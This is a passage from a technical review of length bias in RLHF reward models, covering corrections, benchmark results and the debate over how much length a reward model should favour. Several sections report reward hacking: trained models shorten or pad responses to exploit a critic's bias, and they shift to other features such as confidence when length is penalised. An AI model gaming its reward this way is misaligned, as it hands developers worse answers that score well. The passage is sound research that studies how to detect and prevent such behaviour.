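A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, expressed confidence and quality, and a correction deletes length. Scale each feature to a variance of 1, assume bell curves, and let quality be unrelated to confidence. If $c$ is the correlation between length and quality in the starting language model's own responses, and $\beta$ is the price of drifting from that model, deleting length changes the average quality after training by

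$$-\frac{c}{\beta}.$$

The correction lowers quality if the language model's longer responses tend to be better ($c = 0.5$) and raises it if they tend to ramble ($c = -0.5$), even though the reward model and its benchmark scores are identical in both cases. The paper therefore recommends testing a correction on at least two language models of different origin, either with a short training run or by letting the reward model pick the best of several responses.

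Training can also reveal a length bias that the correction left behind or introduced. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics with scores from a fixed critic model that favoured short responses, and varied the strength of the correction. Without correction, responses became 35.2% shorter. At three increasing strengths of correction, their length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The fully corrected version had the best accuracy for most of its run, but the paper attributes both the 35.2% decrease and the 33.6% increase to exploitation of the reward.

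The final judgement should come from people who compare the old and new language models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. Automatic win rates often disagree about the value of the correction. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label data for DPO, and one combination gave these results on AlpacaEval:

| Reward used for labelling | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
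|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| With length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |
| With neurons replaced | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 |

The length penalty lowered one measure by about seven points and raised the other by seven. Whether it helped depends on whether the missing text was useful, which neither figure shows. The third row is easier to interpret because both win rates rose and the length hardly changed.

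Comparing responses of similar length removes this ambiguity. If people still prefer the new model's responses, brevity can't be the reason. Evaluators can sample several responses from each model and pair those closest in length, though they should report how many prompts yield no match. They should also compare responses at their natural lengths, because those are the responses users will see. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

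### Prompts that call for long or short answers

A reward model that rewards length too much on some prompts and too little on others can look unbiased on average. A better test includes prompts that clearly need a short or a long answer. "What is the capital of Peru?" needs a few words, while "Teach me to change a tyre, step by step" needs many. For each prompt, the reward model scores a short and a long answer, both correct. A model with length bias will score the long answer higher on both prompts, and an over-corrected one will score the short answer higher on both.

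Researchers should sort the prompts before looking at which response won. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts pairs by the winner, calling a pair "length-sensitive" if raters chose the longer response and "length-neutral" if they chose the shorter one. These are the same two groups as in the accuracy split above, so results on them don't show whether a model recognises which questions need long answers.

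Explicit length instructions provide a test with a definite right answer. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of adequate responses in which only one kept to a stated word limit. Ordinary reward models did no better than chance at choosing it, although their scores depended strongly on length.

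### Features left out of the correction

When a correction makes one feature less rewarding, training may exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a small Llama model, a recent reward model and a penalty on every token. The table compares training without the penalty and with the strongest one:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
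| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty was probably the cause. The paper suggests that hedges take up words, so a model trained to be brief drops them.

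Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, though a length penalty might plausibly have encouraged it too. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had behaved badly, those that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

Some evidence suggests that correcting for length doesn't shift the bias to formatting, at least in the scores. Shinoda and colleagues split a benchmark by which response had more paragraphs. After calibration for length, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 87.0% where the preferred response had fewer paragraphs, and fell only from 93.2% to 91.6% where it had more. The correction seems to have reduced the reliance on paragraphs too, which makes sense because long answers have more of them. But the test set was fixed, so the result doesn't show what a language model would do in training.

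None of these studies measured lexical diversity or syntactic complexity after correcting for length. A language model that can no longer gain reward by adding sentences might instead pack more clauses into each one, or replace common words with rarer ones that seem more expert. Once the responses exist, a developer can easily check for this by computing MATTR, mean sentence length and length-adjusted dependency length before and after training, with and without the length correction. The uncorrected run is needed for comparison because ordinary RLHF may also change these features.

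*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published methods and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when the paper retested them. Another twelve reported improvements in trained models but didn't track the other features. The paper asks developers to report length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum.

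### Letting the prompt decide

Some methods try to avoid over-correction by making the reward for length depend on the prompt.

#### Adaptive length bias mitigation

Bu and colleagues start from *ODIN*'s quality and length heads. Instead of discarding the length score after training, they keep it and add a third head that reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + p(x)\, r^L(x,y).$$

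If $p(x)$ is near zero, length hardly affects the score, and a large value raises the scores of long answers. Training combines a Bradley–Terry loss on the total score, a separate one for each head, and *ODIN*'s penalties meant to keep quality and length apart. The extra heads add only 0.75% to the time needed to score a response.

On *WebGPT*'s data, the results were as follows, with $d'$ calculated from the two accuracies:

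| | Right overall | Right when chosen response is longer | Right when it is shorter | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.50 |
| Data balanced by length | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 0.47 |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 0.40 |
| Adaptive method | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 0.60 |

Balancing barely reduced the model's discrimination. Accuracy fell mainly because balancing overcorrected the length preference. The balanced model favoured the longer response in about 48% of pairs, while raters had chosen it in more than half. The adaptive model favoured it in about 60%, close to the raters' rate. Yet the adaptive model's scores had a correlation of only −0.02 with length across prompts, another sign that this correlation is a poor measure of choices within a pair.

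The adaptive method was one point more accurate than the ordinary model, but this gain wasn't consistent. It also beat the ordinary model on a set of Anthropic dialogues (65.1% against 63.4%), but did worse on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and with two other base models. It beat balancing and *ODIN* in all five comparisons, so the evidence that it over-corrects less than they do is stronger than the evidence that it improves on no correction.

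After PPO, responses averaged 228 tokens with the adaptive method, 261 with the ordinary reward model and 206 with *ODIN*. Judged by GPT-4o against the ordinary model's responses, the adaptive method's won 37% of comparisons, lost 28% and tied the rest, while *ODIN*'s won 28% and lost 31%. The responses weren't matched in length, so part of the adaptive method's advantage over *ODIN* may come from a length bias in GPT-4o's judgments.

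#### Response-conditioned modelling

Cai and colleagues first tested how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. When they swapped each prompt for an unrelated one, six reward models still preferred the same response in more than 85% of pairs. Some of this consistency is reasonable, since much of the question can be inferred from two answers on the same topic, but it suggests that the models were not accounting for the length each prompt required.

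Their method adds training pairs in which the response stays the same and the prompt changes. Suppose a chosen response has 200 words. The new prompt repeats the question but asks for at most 100 words, and the model learns to score the response higher under the original prompt. For a rejected response of 80 words, the same limit is one that the response meets, so the model learns to score it higher under the new prompt. With $x_1$ as the limit that the chosen response $y_c$ breaks and $x_2$ as the limit that the rejected response $y_r$ meets, the added loss is

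$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x_1,y_c)\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Both kinds of pair are necessary. With only the first kind, the model can reduce the loss by giving a lower score to any prompt that contains a length limit. Leaving out either kind cut a Llama model's accuracy on a quality test from 72.4% to 58.5% or 52.1%, depending on which was missing.

For that test, GPT-4o rewrote every pair twice, so that the better response was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A model that ranks responses by length alone scores 50%. Across six base models, ordinary reward models scored between 54% and 61%, *ODIN* between 56% and 68%, and the new method between 70% and 73%.

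Cai and colleagues also adapted the method to DPO. The comparison that comes closest to matching length is with R-DPO, Park and colleagues' length-penalised version of DPO. Starting from the same Llama model, the two methods produced responses of similar average length (205 and 216), but the new method won 64.3% of comparisons with the starting model and R-DPO won 42.6%. A language model judged the responses, so the comparison should be repeated with human judges.

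It isn't clear why the method works so well. Both sides of each new pair contain the same response, so the pairs can't directly change a simple weight on length, and neither can Kim and colleagues' equal-length pairs. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to follow length instructions turns a hidden bias into explicit knowledge, but they don't test this directly. The instructions also teach the model to obey a stated limit, not to work out how much detail an ordinary question needs. The method roughly doubles the training data.

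The same idea could extend to vocabulary and syntax, with prompts that ask for "everyday words" or "short sentences". None of the studies discussed here tested this, and a program can check a word limit far more easily than whether a word is common enough.

### How much preference for length is right

The adaptive method learns from raters how much length should count for each prompt. If raters reward padding on controversial questions because they can't check the content, the prompt head will learn to reward it there too. Whether that is a fault depends on what one thinks a reward model should do.

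On the strict view, a reward model should reward extra words only for the content they add, so raters' preference for longer answers is an error that training magnifies. *One Bias After Another* applies this view only to equally correct answers. Zhao and colleagues defend their correction on similar grounds, and note that their language models also improved on conversation and instruction-following benchmarks.

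Bu and colleagues reply that people want different lengths for different questions, and that suppressing length everywhere ignores what users asked for. Cai and colleagues likewise write that forcibly separating quality from length is "not always reasonable". Even Zhao and colleagues, whose objective pushes the correlation towards zero, question whether zero is the right value. They note that people often favour thorough explanations with supporting evidence, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes request more detail.

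Much of this dispute comes from treating two targets as one. The first is zero correlation between score and length, which is hard to defend if good answers tend to be longer. The second is that padding an answer without improving it should not change its score. This is much easier to defend, and answers can still get full credit for evidence and explanation. Zhao and colleagues' doubts count against the first target but not the second.

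The two sides still disagree about words that add no information but may help the reader. Bu and colleagues cite "Explain to me like I'm five" as a request that calls for a longer answer. A good reply might repeat a point or add a second example, which a strict test of content would count as padding. Researchers could test whether these additions deserve credit by giving people replies with and without them, having some skim and others read closely, and then checking what each group understood. If close readers still prefer the longer version, or if people who read it understand more, a reward model should keep the preference for it.
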